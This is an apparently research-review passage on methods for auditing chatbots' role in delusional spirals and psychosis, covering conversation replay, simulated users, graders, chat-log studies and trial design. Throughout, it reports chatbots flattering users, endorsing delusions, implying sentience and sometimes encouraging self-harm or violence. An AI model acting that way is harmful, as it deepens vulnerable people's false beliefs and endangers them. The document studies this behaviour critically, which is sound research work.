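Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Several automated accounts first watched the videos a real person had watched, in the same order, so YouTube had the same history for each account. One account then continued with the videos the person watched next. The others, the counterfactual bots, followed only recommendations, using a fixed rule such as always playing the next suggested video.

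In an invented example, 40% of the videos a man goes on to watch are highly partisan. A bot that has his history but follows only recommendations gets 25%, and a new account with no history gets 5%. An auditor who compared the bot with the new account would correctly conclude that YouTube pushes partisan videos at him, because its response to his history adds 20 percentage points. Comparing the bot with the man would also show that his own later choices add another 15, so he would have watched fewer partisan videos if he had left the choice to YouTube.

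Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that bots following only recommendations watched, on average, less partisan content than the real users chose for themselves. The difference was greatest for the heaviest viewers of partisan content. But the bots started from copies of real users' histories, which earlier recommendations may have shaped. The design therefore measures the effect of YouTube's recommendations from a given point onwards, and doesn't explain how the person got there. The result also applies only to YouTube after its 2019 changes.

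### Replaying a conversation

Researchers can test chatbots with a method closely similar to counterfactual bots, because a model generates each reply from the conversation so far. They can give a model the first 60 messages of a real conversation, as though it had written the earlier replies, and record what it writes next. They can then repeat the test with another model, with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations switched off, or with a different message from the user. Since they change only one thing at a time, that change must explain any consistent difference in the replies.

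Suppose that at message 61 a simulated user writes that his neighbours are sending him signals. If one model agrees and another suggests seeing a doctor, the difference comes from the models. Researchers could then test the model that agreed again, but have the user ask whether he might be unwell. If it now suggests seeing a doctor, its replies depend heavily on what the user says.

A bot on YouTube can keep playing videos after the real person's choices end, but a conversation needs someone to write the next message. The nearest equivalent would be a simulated user who takes over from the real person and writes only "go on". Any new delusional idea after that would have come from the chatbot.

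*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) used a conversation in which a researcher played Lee, a depressed, withdrawn man, to test five models. Over 116 turns with GPT-5 Instant, Lee came to believe that reality was a computer simulation, while the chatbot took the name Anima and claimed to be conscious. The five models received none of this conversation, the first 50 turns, or all of it, followed by the same test messages. In one message, Lee proposed to stop his psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the risk and the safety of each reply from 0 to 3, without knowing which model had written it.

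The history made some models much worse. GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all of it, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history. But GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer. GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after the first 50 turns, and Claude's from 1.96 to 2.79. GPT-5.2 sometimes took Lee's messages as metaphor when it had no history, but with the history it quoted his earlier statements back to him as warning signs.

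A user's existing delusions don't force a chatbot to agree with him. All five models received the same words from Lee, and two consistently challenged him. This is strong evidence about the models, but it comes from one invented conversation, and the team usually collected only one reply to each message.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers cut the transcripts into 589 histories of up to 20 messages. At each of the person's messages, they gave a new model the real conversation up to that point and had another model grade the reply. They then returned to the original transcript for the next message. The table shows two of the 16 graded behaviours, each measured in conversations where the original chatbot had displayed it.

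| Model | Replies that endorsed a delusion | Replies that discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots (mostly GPT-4o) | 85.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |

GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but it endorsed far fewer delusions when the team tested it again. Much of this difference probably arises because the team picked passages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, and even the same model will tend to do better on a second attempt at those. The retest also lacked the hidden instructions and memory that the original chatbot may have had. The retested GPT-4o is therefore a fairer baseline for the newer models than the original replies are. GPT-5.4 is still a very large improvement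 on that baseline, while Grok 4.20 is worse.

Summary scores can be misleading. Moore and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 showed "delusional" behaviour in 15.6% of replies, but it almost never endorsed a delusion. The category includes talk of metaphysical themes, which appeared in 41.1% of the model's replies in the relevant conversations. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, also endorsed few delusions, but it discouraged self-harm less often than any other model in the audit.

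Adding 350 earlier messages raised the share of GPT-5.4's replies that failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Nicholls and colleagues found that a longer history made GPT-5.2 safer, perhaps because Lee's history consisted almost entirely of warning signs, while real conversations also cover other subjects. The effect of a long history seems to depend on its content as well as on the model.

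Both teams placed models in conversations that another model had helped to write. A chatbot that would have challenged Lee at his third message could not do so, and its own conversation with him might never have reached a fiftieth. Replay is therefore useful for testing how a chatbot treats someone who already has a delusion, but poorly suited to testing whether it would have led him into one. Neither team varied whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations, so the effect of such memory remains largely unknown.

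### Scripted or adaptive users

Researchers can write all the user's messages in advance to see how a chatbot behaves from the beginning of a conversation. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) was an early example, with simulated users who moved from ordinary questions to fixed delusions. According to McGill University, the study tested eight models on 16 scenarios of 12 turns each, half stating the delusion openly and half only implying it. Many of the models confirmed the delusions. Those models are now old, but later audits still simulate users who deteriorate in stages.

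For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 messages in the voice of a stressed, isolated man in the prodrome of psychosis. He begins by asking about online privacy and gradually comes to believe that technology is targeting him. In late 2025, they sent the messages to each of 15 models, one per simulated day. Four psychology students rated whether each reply treated his experiences as a possible mental health problem.

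Claude Haiku 4.5 did so by day 3 and immediately advised him to stop using the chatbot. GPT-5.1 Instant first did so on day 7 and was consistent from day 21, but it never advised him to step away from the chatbot. GPT-4o took until day 22. Four models, including DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, never did so in 30 days. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took only six days, unlike Claude Sonnet 4, so knowing which company's chatbot a patient used would reveal little without the version.

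Claude Haiku raised the possibility of illness by day 3, when the simulated user had written only that he was tired, had seen suspiciously well-matched adverts, and had lain awake thinking about being watched through his devices. Sterna and colleagues call this response premature because it left little room to discuss ordinary explanations. Other clinicians might welcome it. An audit can measure when a chatbot raises the possibility of illness, but it can't determine the best time to do so.

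A fixed script ensures that every model receives the same messages, but it also prevents the simulated user from reacting to the replies. After Claude Haiku told the man on day 3 to stop, his messages continued as scripted. A real man might have seen a doctor, argued, or switched to a more agreeable chatbot, so the rest of the conversation with Claude Haiku might never have taken place.

An adaptive simulated user responds to what the chatbot writes, so the two can reinforce each other as they might in life. But this also means that the chatbots being compared no longer face the same user. If one chatbot flatters the user in its second reply, the user may become bolder and send it more difficult messages than the other chatbot receives. Researchers should therefore compare whole conversations, because a difference between the chatbots at the tenth message may come partly from the user.

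The instructions for an adaptive user also strongly affect what an audit tests. Weilnhammer and colleagues told theirs to provoke failures, which tests how a chatbot holds up under pressure. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, told theirs to be trusting and open to strange ideas but to let the chatbot lead, which tests whether it will mislead a credulous person. A high failure rate on the first test doesn't imply a high rate on the second.

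Simulated users can also be unrealistic. In one conversation that Kirgis and colleagues ran, the simulated user kept chatting while reportedly riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, and ChatGPT went along with it. Clinicians who read exchanges from the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues rated 80% of them as broadly plausible or better, but these ratings don't show how often real users write such things.

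### Short or long conversations

Most audits are much shorter than the conversations that worry clinicians. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) notes that newer tests often use five turns, while harmful spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. It cites a 40-turn OpenAI test of conversations about suicide or self-harm. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October version was more stable. A five-turn test could have missed most of that difference.

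Short tests can also make a chatbot look less safe than it is. GPT-5.2 was least safe when it had no information about Lee, so an auditor who sent only single messages would have underestimated its safety.

Average scores also hide changes during a conversation. In the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to outside help about equally often in the ChatGPT app. But GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased towards the end, when the user needed them more. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested three OpenAI models with identical scripts. GPT-4o's average score for detecting a crisis was modestly lower than GPT-5-mini's (8.41 versus 9.20 out of 10). But in a scenario about a child who self-harms, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 as the child began to disclose the self-harm, while GPT-5-mini never scored below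 7.8. GPT-5-mini did slightly worse than GPT-4o at avoiding unsafe advice. These scores all come from one automated grader.

Long audits cost more and are harder to interpret. A 200-message conversation differs from a 20-message one in what the user has revealed, what the chatbot has already agreed to, and how much text the model has to process. Moore and colleagues tried to separate the effect of length from that of the chatbot's earlier behaviour. They estimated that 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, after allowing for how often it had already occurred.

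### Programming interface or consumer app

Most auditors reach models through a programming interface, which lets software send thousands of messages. The public uses an app, which may add hidden instructions, filters and memory, or pass a sensitive conversation to a different model. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether this changes how models behave. They ran 14 conversations of 20 turns with each of two models, once through the interface and once through the ChatGPT app, where research assistants copied the messages across by hand. Graders added up the strength of every harmful behaviour they saw, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion.

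| | Programming interface | ChatGPT app |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, harmful behaviour per turn | 12.70 | 7.40 |
| GPT-5, harmful behaviour per turn | 1.95 | 2.26 |

GPT-4o appears 6.5 times as harmful as GPT-5 when tested through the interface (12.70 / 1.95), but only 3.3 times as harmful in the app (7.40 / 2.26). The models rank in the same order in both tests, so testing through the interface may be good enough for choosing between them. It would be a poor way to estimate how much harmful text app users received.

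Researchers also can't correct for the difference with a simple rule. GPT-4o did worse through the interface than in the app here, but in the replays by Moore and colleagues it did better through the interface than in the original conversations. Selection of the worst passages probably explains part of the contrast, and the two teams also tested different versions of the model.

Results from the interface also change over time. Kirgis and colleagues compared their GPT-5 results from early October 2025 with an earlier run of the same 14 scenarios in mid-August. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour, but by October the model offered under the same name showed more protective than harmful behaviour. An audit therefore shows how a model behaved on a particular date. If a patient fell ill in August, an October audit could easily miss harmful behaviour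 in the chatbot he had used, and repeating the August test would require access to a version that the company may have withdrawn.

Testing in the app has its own weaknesses. The manual work kept the sample small. The researchers also used temporary chats so that one conversation would not influence the next, which removed the memory that a long-term user might have switched on.

### Human or model graders

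Human graders often disagree about the same reply. In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of concerning behaviour, and the correlation between two clinicians who rated the same reply was 0.41 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation between a clinician and the automated grader was 0.49. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar pattern with research assistants, who agreed least about harmful advice, where the correlation was 0.09.

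The automated grader may be more consistent than a clinician without being more accurate, because it can make the same mistake every time. Using two models as graders only partly guards against this. The two graders that Weilnhammer and colleagues compared had a correlation of 0.91, which could reflect shared errors as well as shared accuracy. Keeman and Keeman cite research in which apologetic wording alone could change which reply an automated grader judged safer.

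A grader may also give better scores to models from its own company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 1.02, in an audit where Claude models played the users and graded the replies. When the team retested it with GPT-5 in both roles, its score worsened to 1.9. That is still better than the next model's 3.02, but Claude models graded that one. The team would need to retest all nine chatbots with GPT-5 as the grader to find out how much of the lead remains.

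Better definitions can improve human grading. Sterna and colleagues' raters at first hardly agreed on whether a chatbot had advised the man to disengage, because some counted any suggestion to see a professional as such advice. The team then wrote separate definitions for advice to see a professional and advice to stop using the chatbot. Two coders using them agreed on 95% of replies about stopping. Automated graders would probably benefit from the same precision, and researchers could have people check a random sample of the automated scores and all the most serious cases.

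### From replies to patients

An audit shows how a chatbot responds to a given kind of user. It doesn't show how many such users the chatbot has, so the chatbot with the highest rate of harmful replies may not produce the most of them. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, tested ten chatbots with messages about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Arya, a chatbot from the fringe platform Gab, gave high-risk replies to 162 of 180 messages. Mainstream chatbots did so about once in 30 messages. If people sent mainstream chatbots a thousand such messages for every one they sent to Arya (an invented ratio), the mainstream chatbots would produce about 37 times as many high-risk replies as Arya.

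The effect of the replies on a person is also unknown. Imagine that one model endorses the delusions of 60% of users who express one, and another model endorses those of 10%. If 10,000 such users talked to the first model instead of the second, then:

extra cases of worsening = 10,000 × (0.60 − 0.10) × added risk per endorsed user

The audit measures only the middle term. The first model causes 50 extra cases if an endorsement raises a person's risk of getting worse by one percentage point, but none if the endorsement makes no difference because the person was already certain.

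Audits can also test remedies, but again only by their effect on the text of a conversation. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* reports that when Weilnhammer and colleagues intervened early in a conversation, the chatbot's behaviour improved for the next five exchanges. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, reduced the escalation of delusional language by adjusting the chatbot's replies to a running score of how delusional the user sounded. Simulated users have no illness to recover from, so neither result shows that the remedy would help real people. A real user who starts to write more calmly may have stopped mentioning his beliefs because the chatbot kept disagreeing with them.

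Morrin and colleagues point out that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that some of the patients at highest risk say the least. They recommend asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, and how strongly they want to continue. They also recommend recording how people sleep that night. A chatbot that harms someone by keeping them awake could still pass every audit described here.

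## Reading real conversations for the order of events

Audits show how a chatbot responds to an invented user, but researchers need real conversation logs to find out what a chatbot and a person who became ill said to each other.

### What a log adds to an interview

For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who said they had lost touch with reality through chatbot use. An interview can reveal how firmly someone believed an idea, how they were sleeping and what was happening at home. But people who now blame the chatbot may misremember whether they or the chatbot first raised an idea.

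A chat log can correct a user's memory of the order of events. Suppose a man recalls that ChatGPT told him in May that he had discovered a new law of physics. His log might show that he proposed the law himself in April, that the chatbot then compared him to Einstein, and that he had been sending messages at four in the morning since March. In that case, the idea was his, the chatbot strengthened it, and his sleep had probably changed before he mentioned it. But he may have had the idea for months before he typed it, so the log shows only that he had it by April.

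ChatGPT's official export records the time of each message and the model that replied, but a PDF usually doesn't. When a user edits a message or asks for a different reply, the export also keeps the earlier versions. Researchers usually follow one version of a conversation from start to finish, so if a user rejected two sceptical replies and kept a third that agreed with him, the chatbot would appear to have agreed at once.

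### Nineteen people who reported harm

In March 2026 Moore, Anthis and colleagues, a team led from Stanford University, released *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, which they believe is the first in-depth study of such logs. They analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people, whom they found through a public survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, the support group that also collected the reports Morrin and colleagues studied. Some people may therefore appear in both studies, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if the samples were separate.

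The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing loneliness. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then applied the codes to every message, using the three preceding messages as context. Three participants supplied 57% of all the messages, so the team calculated a rate for each participant and averaged the rates. The table shows some of these averages and how many of the model's labels human raters confirmed in a small sample for each code.

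| Code | Average share of messages | Labels confirmed by most raters |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User treats the chatbot as a person | 18.7% | 10 of 13 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

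Many of the frequencies are probably too high. When the team checked 280 randomly chosen labels, covering all the codes, the model had marked a code as present in 49 of them, but most human raters did so in only 25. The figure for claims of sentience looks fairly reliable, but the one for grand significance does not. Moore and colleagues also report sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but they count restating what the user has just said as sycophancy, and good listeners do that too.

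Two of the researchers read every message that the model had labelled as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. Chatbots discouraged self-harm after 56.4% of the suicidal messages and encouraged or facilitated it after 9.9%. They discouraged violence after 16.7% of the violent messages and encouraged it after 33.3%. The replies that encouraged harm were dangerous, but the percentages are not reliable estimates of how chatbots usually respond, because only two participants sent five or more violent messages and raters confirmed just three of the ten labels they checked for facilitating violence.

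Events don't happen in the same order in every log. One user came to believe there was a way to see the future after the chatbot explained physics incorrectly. Another pasted in a lot of text about AI consciousness, and the conversation then built on it. A third brought articles and friends' accounts that contradicted their belief, and the chatbot dismissed them. The third log is the most troubling of the three because the user was still looking for contrary evidence.

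Some of the statistical patterns are harder to interpret. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Part of that increase must come from romantic messages clustering in romantic conversations, whoever started them. Conversations also continued for longer after messages expressing romantic interest, but people already attached to a chatbot will both write such messages and keep talking.

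The team had no diagnoses or medical outcomes for the users. Jared Moore, who led the study, said that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals (Dupré, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, 2026). The logs support that wording, but they don't show that the chatbots made anyone ill.

### Separating the user's influence from the chatbot's

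In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the same 19 people's logs to estimate how users and chatbots influenced each other. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. They then estimated the user's influence on the chatbot, the chatbot's influence on the user, and the influence of each on its own later messages.

In their model, every delusional message gives a push towards further delusional messages. The push fades with each turn, and pushes from several messages add up. The model works in log-odds, a scale on which statisticians can add such effects together. For a user's message:

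log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + 1.25 × *C* + 1.01 × *U*

Here *C* is the remaining influence of the chatbot's earlier messages, and *U* is the remaining influence of the user's own. After *k* turns, one delusional message contributes e^(−λ*k*), where λ is the rate at which this influence fades. The chatbot's messages have a matching equation. The last two columns of the table convert the estimates into the effect of a single delusional message on the odds of another.

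| Influence | Strength | Turns until half has faded | Odds at the next turn | Odds at the third turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | × 1.06 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | × 1.10 |
| User on own messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on own messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | × 1.7 |

In the model, a typical participant's message at the start of a conversation has about a 5% chance of endorsing a delusion. One delusional reply from the chatbot raises this to about 8%. One delusional message from the user raises the chance of a delusional reply from about 7% to 21%.

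The chatbot's influence on the user lasts longer than the user's influence on the chatbot, as Mehta and colleagues emphasise, but both fade by half in less than one turn. Even if every reply endorsed a delusion, the chatbot's direct influence would multiply the user's odds of writing a delusional message by only about 2.5. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest overall. Averaged over all its messages, it roughly tripled the odds of a delusional reply, while each of the other three kinds of influence raised the odds by half or less.

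The result is plausible because a chatbot's earlier replies feed into its later ones. If the effect is causal, auditors should test whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, and starting a new conversation might help the user. But the effect may depend on the model. Most of these messages whose model was known came from GPT-4o. When Nicholls and colleagues replayed a delusional conversation to newer models, two of them became safer.

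### What must be true for the estimates to show causes

Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version of the model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user, and it predicted users' messages significantly worse. This is evidence of Granger causality, which means that one series of events helps to predict another even after accounting for the second series' own past. A falling barometer helps to predict rain in this way without causing it. With about 181,000 user messages, even a weak influence would have been statistically significant.

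The comparison is evidence against the idea that the chatbot only echoes the user, but the user's developing illness could still be driving both sides of the conversation. Suppose a man writes, "Isn't it strange that this number keeps appearing?" and a rater labels the message as not delusional. The chatbot replies that the number is a signal, and the man answers that he has been chosen. This exchange adds to the model's estimate of the chatbot's influence, though he may have believed he was chosen before he wrote anything. To read the estimate as causal, we must assume that the earlier yes-or-no labels capture everything about the user's state of mind that affects what comes next.

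Changes of subject cause a similar problem. If a user and a chatbot discuss a cosmic discovery for an hour and then discuss dinner, delusional messages from both sides will cluster in the first hour. All four influences could then appear positive even if neither side influenced the other.

Some of the apparent influence may come from the labelling, because the software read the three preceding messages before judging each one. If a user writes "Yes, exactly" after a delusional reply, the software is likely to label it as endorsing a delusion, even though the words alone don't express one. That may be the right label, but it makes each side's score depend partly on what the other side said. Labelling a sample of messages without the chatbot's replies would show how much this affects the results.

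Other assumptions could hide an effect. The model resets all influence to zero when a new conversation begins, although a user may return the next morning still convinced and the chatbot may have stored memories. It also measures time in turns instead of hours, so it treats a reply after ten seconds the same as one after a night's sleep. The labels describe messages rather than beliefs, so a slow rise in a user's conviction could go unrecorded.

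Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to provoke such episodes in an experiment, but real conversations already contain some of the random variation an experimenter would introduce. Chatbots generate their words partly at random, so the same model will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this variation in existing logs from 15 models to measure how refusals affect users. For about half of the models with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message.

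Researchers could compare people who opened a conversation with almost the same strange claim but, by chance, received either agreement or doubt from the chatbot. If those who received agreement then wrote with more certainty, their earlier conviction would be an unlikely explanation, since it could not have affected which reply the chatbot randomly produced. The method works only for the first reply, before the conversations diverge, and only if no stored memory or hidden difference in wording influenced that reply. Near-identical messages are also rare in long, personal conversations, and writing a more certain second message is very different from developing a psychotic illness.

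### A week of conversations with Claude

Logs from people who report harm can't show how common such conversations are. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, the team had language models rate and summarise the conversations. One rating was for "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation would give the user false beliefs. A conversation counted as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or fabricated information.

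Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief or acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret.

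These are shares of conversations, so one person with 20 severe conversations counts 20 times. The severe category also includes fabricated facts that have nothing to do with psychosis. The automated ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. A moderate case wrongly rated severe would still be within one level, and a few such errors could greatly change the measured rate of something this rare.

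In most groups of conversations with moderate or severe ratings, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Typically a user voiced a suspicion, Claude emphatically confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. Claude seldom invented the belief. This fits the loop that Mehta and colleagues propose, but these conversations were selected for how distorted they became. Conversations in which a suspicion arose and then faded might have been left out, so we can't tell from this finding how often suspicions escalate.

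Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they examined each conversation separately and could not follow people over time. They mostly measured the potential for distortion, because transcripts rarely show a user's beliefs or later actions. Other companies' chatbots may also behave differently. In *When AI Colludes*, the psychiatrist Hina Tahseen concludes that the study does not show "that users were demonstrably misled".

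The team also found that moderate and severe ratings became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They used over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic keeps those for longer. The rise could reflect changes in Claude, in who gives feedback, or in how much people are willing to disclose, and the team could not separate these explanations.

### Adding clinical records

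Tahseen points out that psychiatrists check a patient's account against what they observe and what relatives report. Someone reading only a chat log can't do this, so they may not be able to tell whether a woman who tells a chatbot that her husband is tracking her phone is deluded or right.

Clinical records could help establish the order of events. UCSF has announced a study with Stanford that will compare mentally ill patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. If a patient's clinical notes date her first odd ideas to April, for example, researchers could look at what she and the chatbot wrote in March. They could also see whether her messages changed after she stopped a medicine. No results appear to have come out by early December 2026.

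Karthik Sarma hopes to find markers in the logs that predict a mental health crisis, so that companies could restrict access or, for children, alert parents. A marker can be useful even if the chatbot has done no harm. For example, messages sent throughout the night might predict mania simply because manic people sleep little. Since all participants will already have a mental illness, the study may help explain why some patients get worse, but it is poorly suited to explaining why they first became ill.

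### Comparing patients with similar users

The main weakness of the existing log studies is that they have no comparison group. On its recruitment page, SPIRALS, the Stanford-led research project, asks, "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?" Moore and colleagues also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. They could therefore describe what happened to their participants, but not what was unusual about it. Chatbots praised or encouraged these users in 65% of replies. If GPT-4o did so just as often with people who stayed well, praise alone could not explain why these users became deluded.

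Like the Human Line Project's web form, this recruitment probably misses people whose chatbots urged them to see a doctor. Sycophancy would then be common in the donated logs even if it had no effect on who became ill.

A case-control study would fix much of this. It starts with people who became ill (the cases) and similar people who did not (the controls), then looks back for differences. Ordinary users are willing to share their logs. Sehgal and colleagues analysed the ChatGPT histories of 766 people, and for *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) paid volunteers to upload at least six months of conversations. But many volunteers can drop out or prove unsuitable. Of the 281 people eligible for the second study, the team screened 203 for valid donations and used the histories of 22.

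The cases should be people in a first psychotic episode who used a chatbot, whether or not they blame it. Controls could match them on age, sex, area and how much they used chatbots a year before the episode. Matching on use in the month before it would be a mistake, because a chatbot may do harm partly by leading people to use it more. A second control group of people who had similar early symptoms but did not become psychotic would help separate the chatbot's effect from that of the early symptoms.

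A clinician who has not seen the logs should date each patient's earliest symptom from interviews, relatives' accounts and medical notes. Each control then takes the same calendar date as the matching patient, and researchers compare only what came before it. Suppose they count people whose chatbot endorsed an implausible idea at least once. In the year before the patients entered hospital, this happened to 60% of patients and 20% of controls. In the year before the earliest symptom, it happened to 25% and 20%. Then:

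odds ratio before hospital = (0.60 / 0.40) / (0.20 / 0.80) = 6

odds ratio before the earliest symptom = (0.25 / 0.75) / (0.20 / 0.80) ≈ 1.3

In this invented example, most of the difference appeared after the illness had begun, when patients were voicing more delusions for the chatbot to endorse. Those endorsements may still have made the illness worse. To test that, researchers would compare patients whose early symptoms were equally severe and check whether those who received more endorsement got worse faster afterwards. Because nobody can date a gradual onset exactly, they should also repeat the main analysis with the onset date set one, three and six months earlier.

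The people who code the messages should not know who became ill, so they would receive extracts in random order, with references to hospital removed. For each implausible belief, they would record who mentioned it first, how tentatively, and whether the next reply challenged, repeated or strengthened it. Researchers should then compare the chatbots' replies to similar statements from patients and controls.

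Such a study would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% of patients and 20% of controls. If half of patients used chatbots and a third of those shared their logs, a region with 350 new cases a year would supply about 58 patients annually. Recruitment there would take five years, so several regions would have to work together.

### Who donates, and what is missing

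People who donate logs can change the result by choosing what to share. Five of the 19 participants in the Stanford study gave only one conversation, leaving no record of how their use had changed beforehand. Others may have deleted chats out of shame or fear of being watched. If patients delete their strangest conversations more often than controls do, a harmful effect will look smaller than it is.

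Refusals can have the opposite effect. Suppose 40% of patients and 40% of controls have had intense, intimate conversations with a chatbot. All the patients donate their conversations, because they want to understand what happened to them. Half of the controls who had intimate conversations are too embarrassed to donate, but all the other controls do. Of every 100 controls, 80 then donate, and 20 of those 80 (25%) have had intimate conversations. The odds of having had such conversations would appear twice as high among patients as among controls, although the true rates were equal.

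The most severely ill patients are the hardest to include. Some can't give valid consent while psychotic, some distrust researchers, some never recover enough to be asked again, and others have died. One participant in the Stanford study died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, and the team accepted logs from relatives as well as users. A study that enrolled only recovered patients would miss many of the worst outcomes, and its results might suggest that delusions involving chatbots usually pass quickly.

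Researchers can reduce these problems by asking for a complete official export instead of selected conversations, and by returning to patients once they are well enough to decide. They should ask people who refuse to share their conversations for a few basic facts, such as their weekly hours of chatbot use, to see how they differ from donors. Company records might reveal gaps in an export, though obtaining them raises legal questions. Some people might also agree to take part if software on their own computer labeled each message and sent only the labels, which are all that the model used by Mehta and colleagues requires.

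## Running randomised experiments on a rare and serious outcome

Researchers can't tell from conversation logs whether people whose chatbots agreed with them already differed from other users before the first message. A randomised experiment avoids this problem because researchers assign each participant a chatbot at random. But psychosis is rare, so a trial needs a great many participants, and researchers can't ethically give people a chatbot they expect to cause psychosis in some of them. The trials so far have measured milder outcomes over a few weeks at most.

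### What random assignment removes and what it leaves

If researchers had assigned heavy use among the imaginary million people by tossing a coin, about 2% of each group would have been prone to psychosis, and the threefold difference in illness would have disappeared. Random assignment would also have spread isolation, earlier sleep loss and unnoticed early symptoms about evenly between the groups, even if researchers had never measured or thought of them.

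Chance can still leave the groups uneven. A trial of 1,000 people would include about 20 who are prone to psychosis, and about one time in four, random assignment would put 13 or more of them in the same group. Statistical tests allow for such imbalances, which matter less as a trial gets larger.

Random assignment doesn't control what happens afterwards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several common problems in trials of AI: people in the comparison group may use a chatbot anyway, the company may update the model during the study, and participants may drop out. Researchers usually handle the first problem by comparing people according to the group they were assigned to, whatever they actually did. If researchers excluded everyone who stopped using the chatbot, for example, they might exclude the people it had frightened. The drawback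 is that the measured effect shrinks as more people ignore their assignment.

Dropout is harder to fix, and researchers would need hospital records to trace the people who left, as they would in a cohort study.

### How many people a trial needs

If *p*₁ is the risk in one group (or "arm") of a trial and *p*₂ the risk in the other, then:

people per arm = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

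The number 7.85 reflects two conventional standards, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. Suppose a chatbot doubles the risk of a psychotic disorder from 25 to 50 per 100,000 people a year. Then:

people per arm ≈ 7.85 × (0.00025 + 0.0005) / 0.00025² ≈ 94,000

Researchers would have to follow about 188,000 people for a year and would expect only about 24 cases in one arm and 47 in the other. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the total to about 320,000 people, or 160,000 per arm. The table shows how strongly the required number of participants depends on the size of the effect and on who takes part.

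| Participants | Yearly risk in the two arms | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| General public, risk rises by a tenth | 25 and 27.5 per 100,000 | 6.6 million |
| General public, risk doubles | 25 and 50 per 100,000 | 94,000 |
| Patients at a high-risk clinic | 15% and 20% | 900 |

High-risk clinics treat people with mild or brief psychotic symptoms who may go on to develop full psychosis. If 15% of patients do so within a year, a trial would need about 1,800 patients in total to detect a rise to 20%, and several clinics could recruit them together. The trial would test whether chatbots push people from early symptoms into full psychosis, but it would provide little evidence about people without symptoms.

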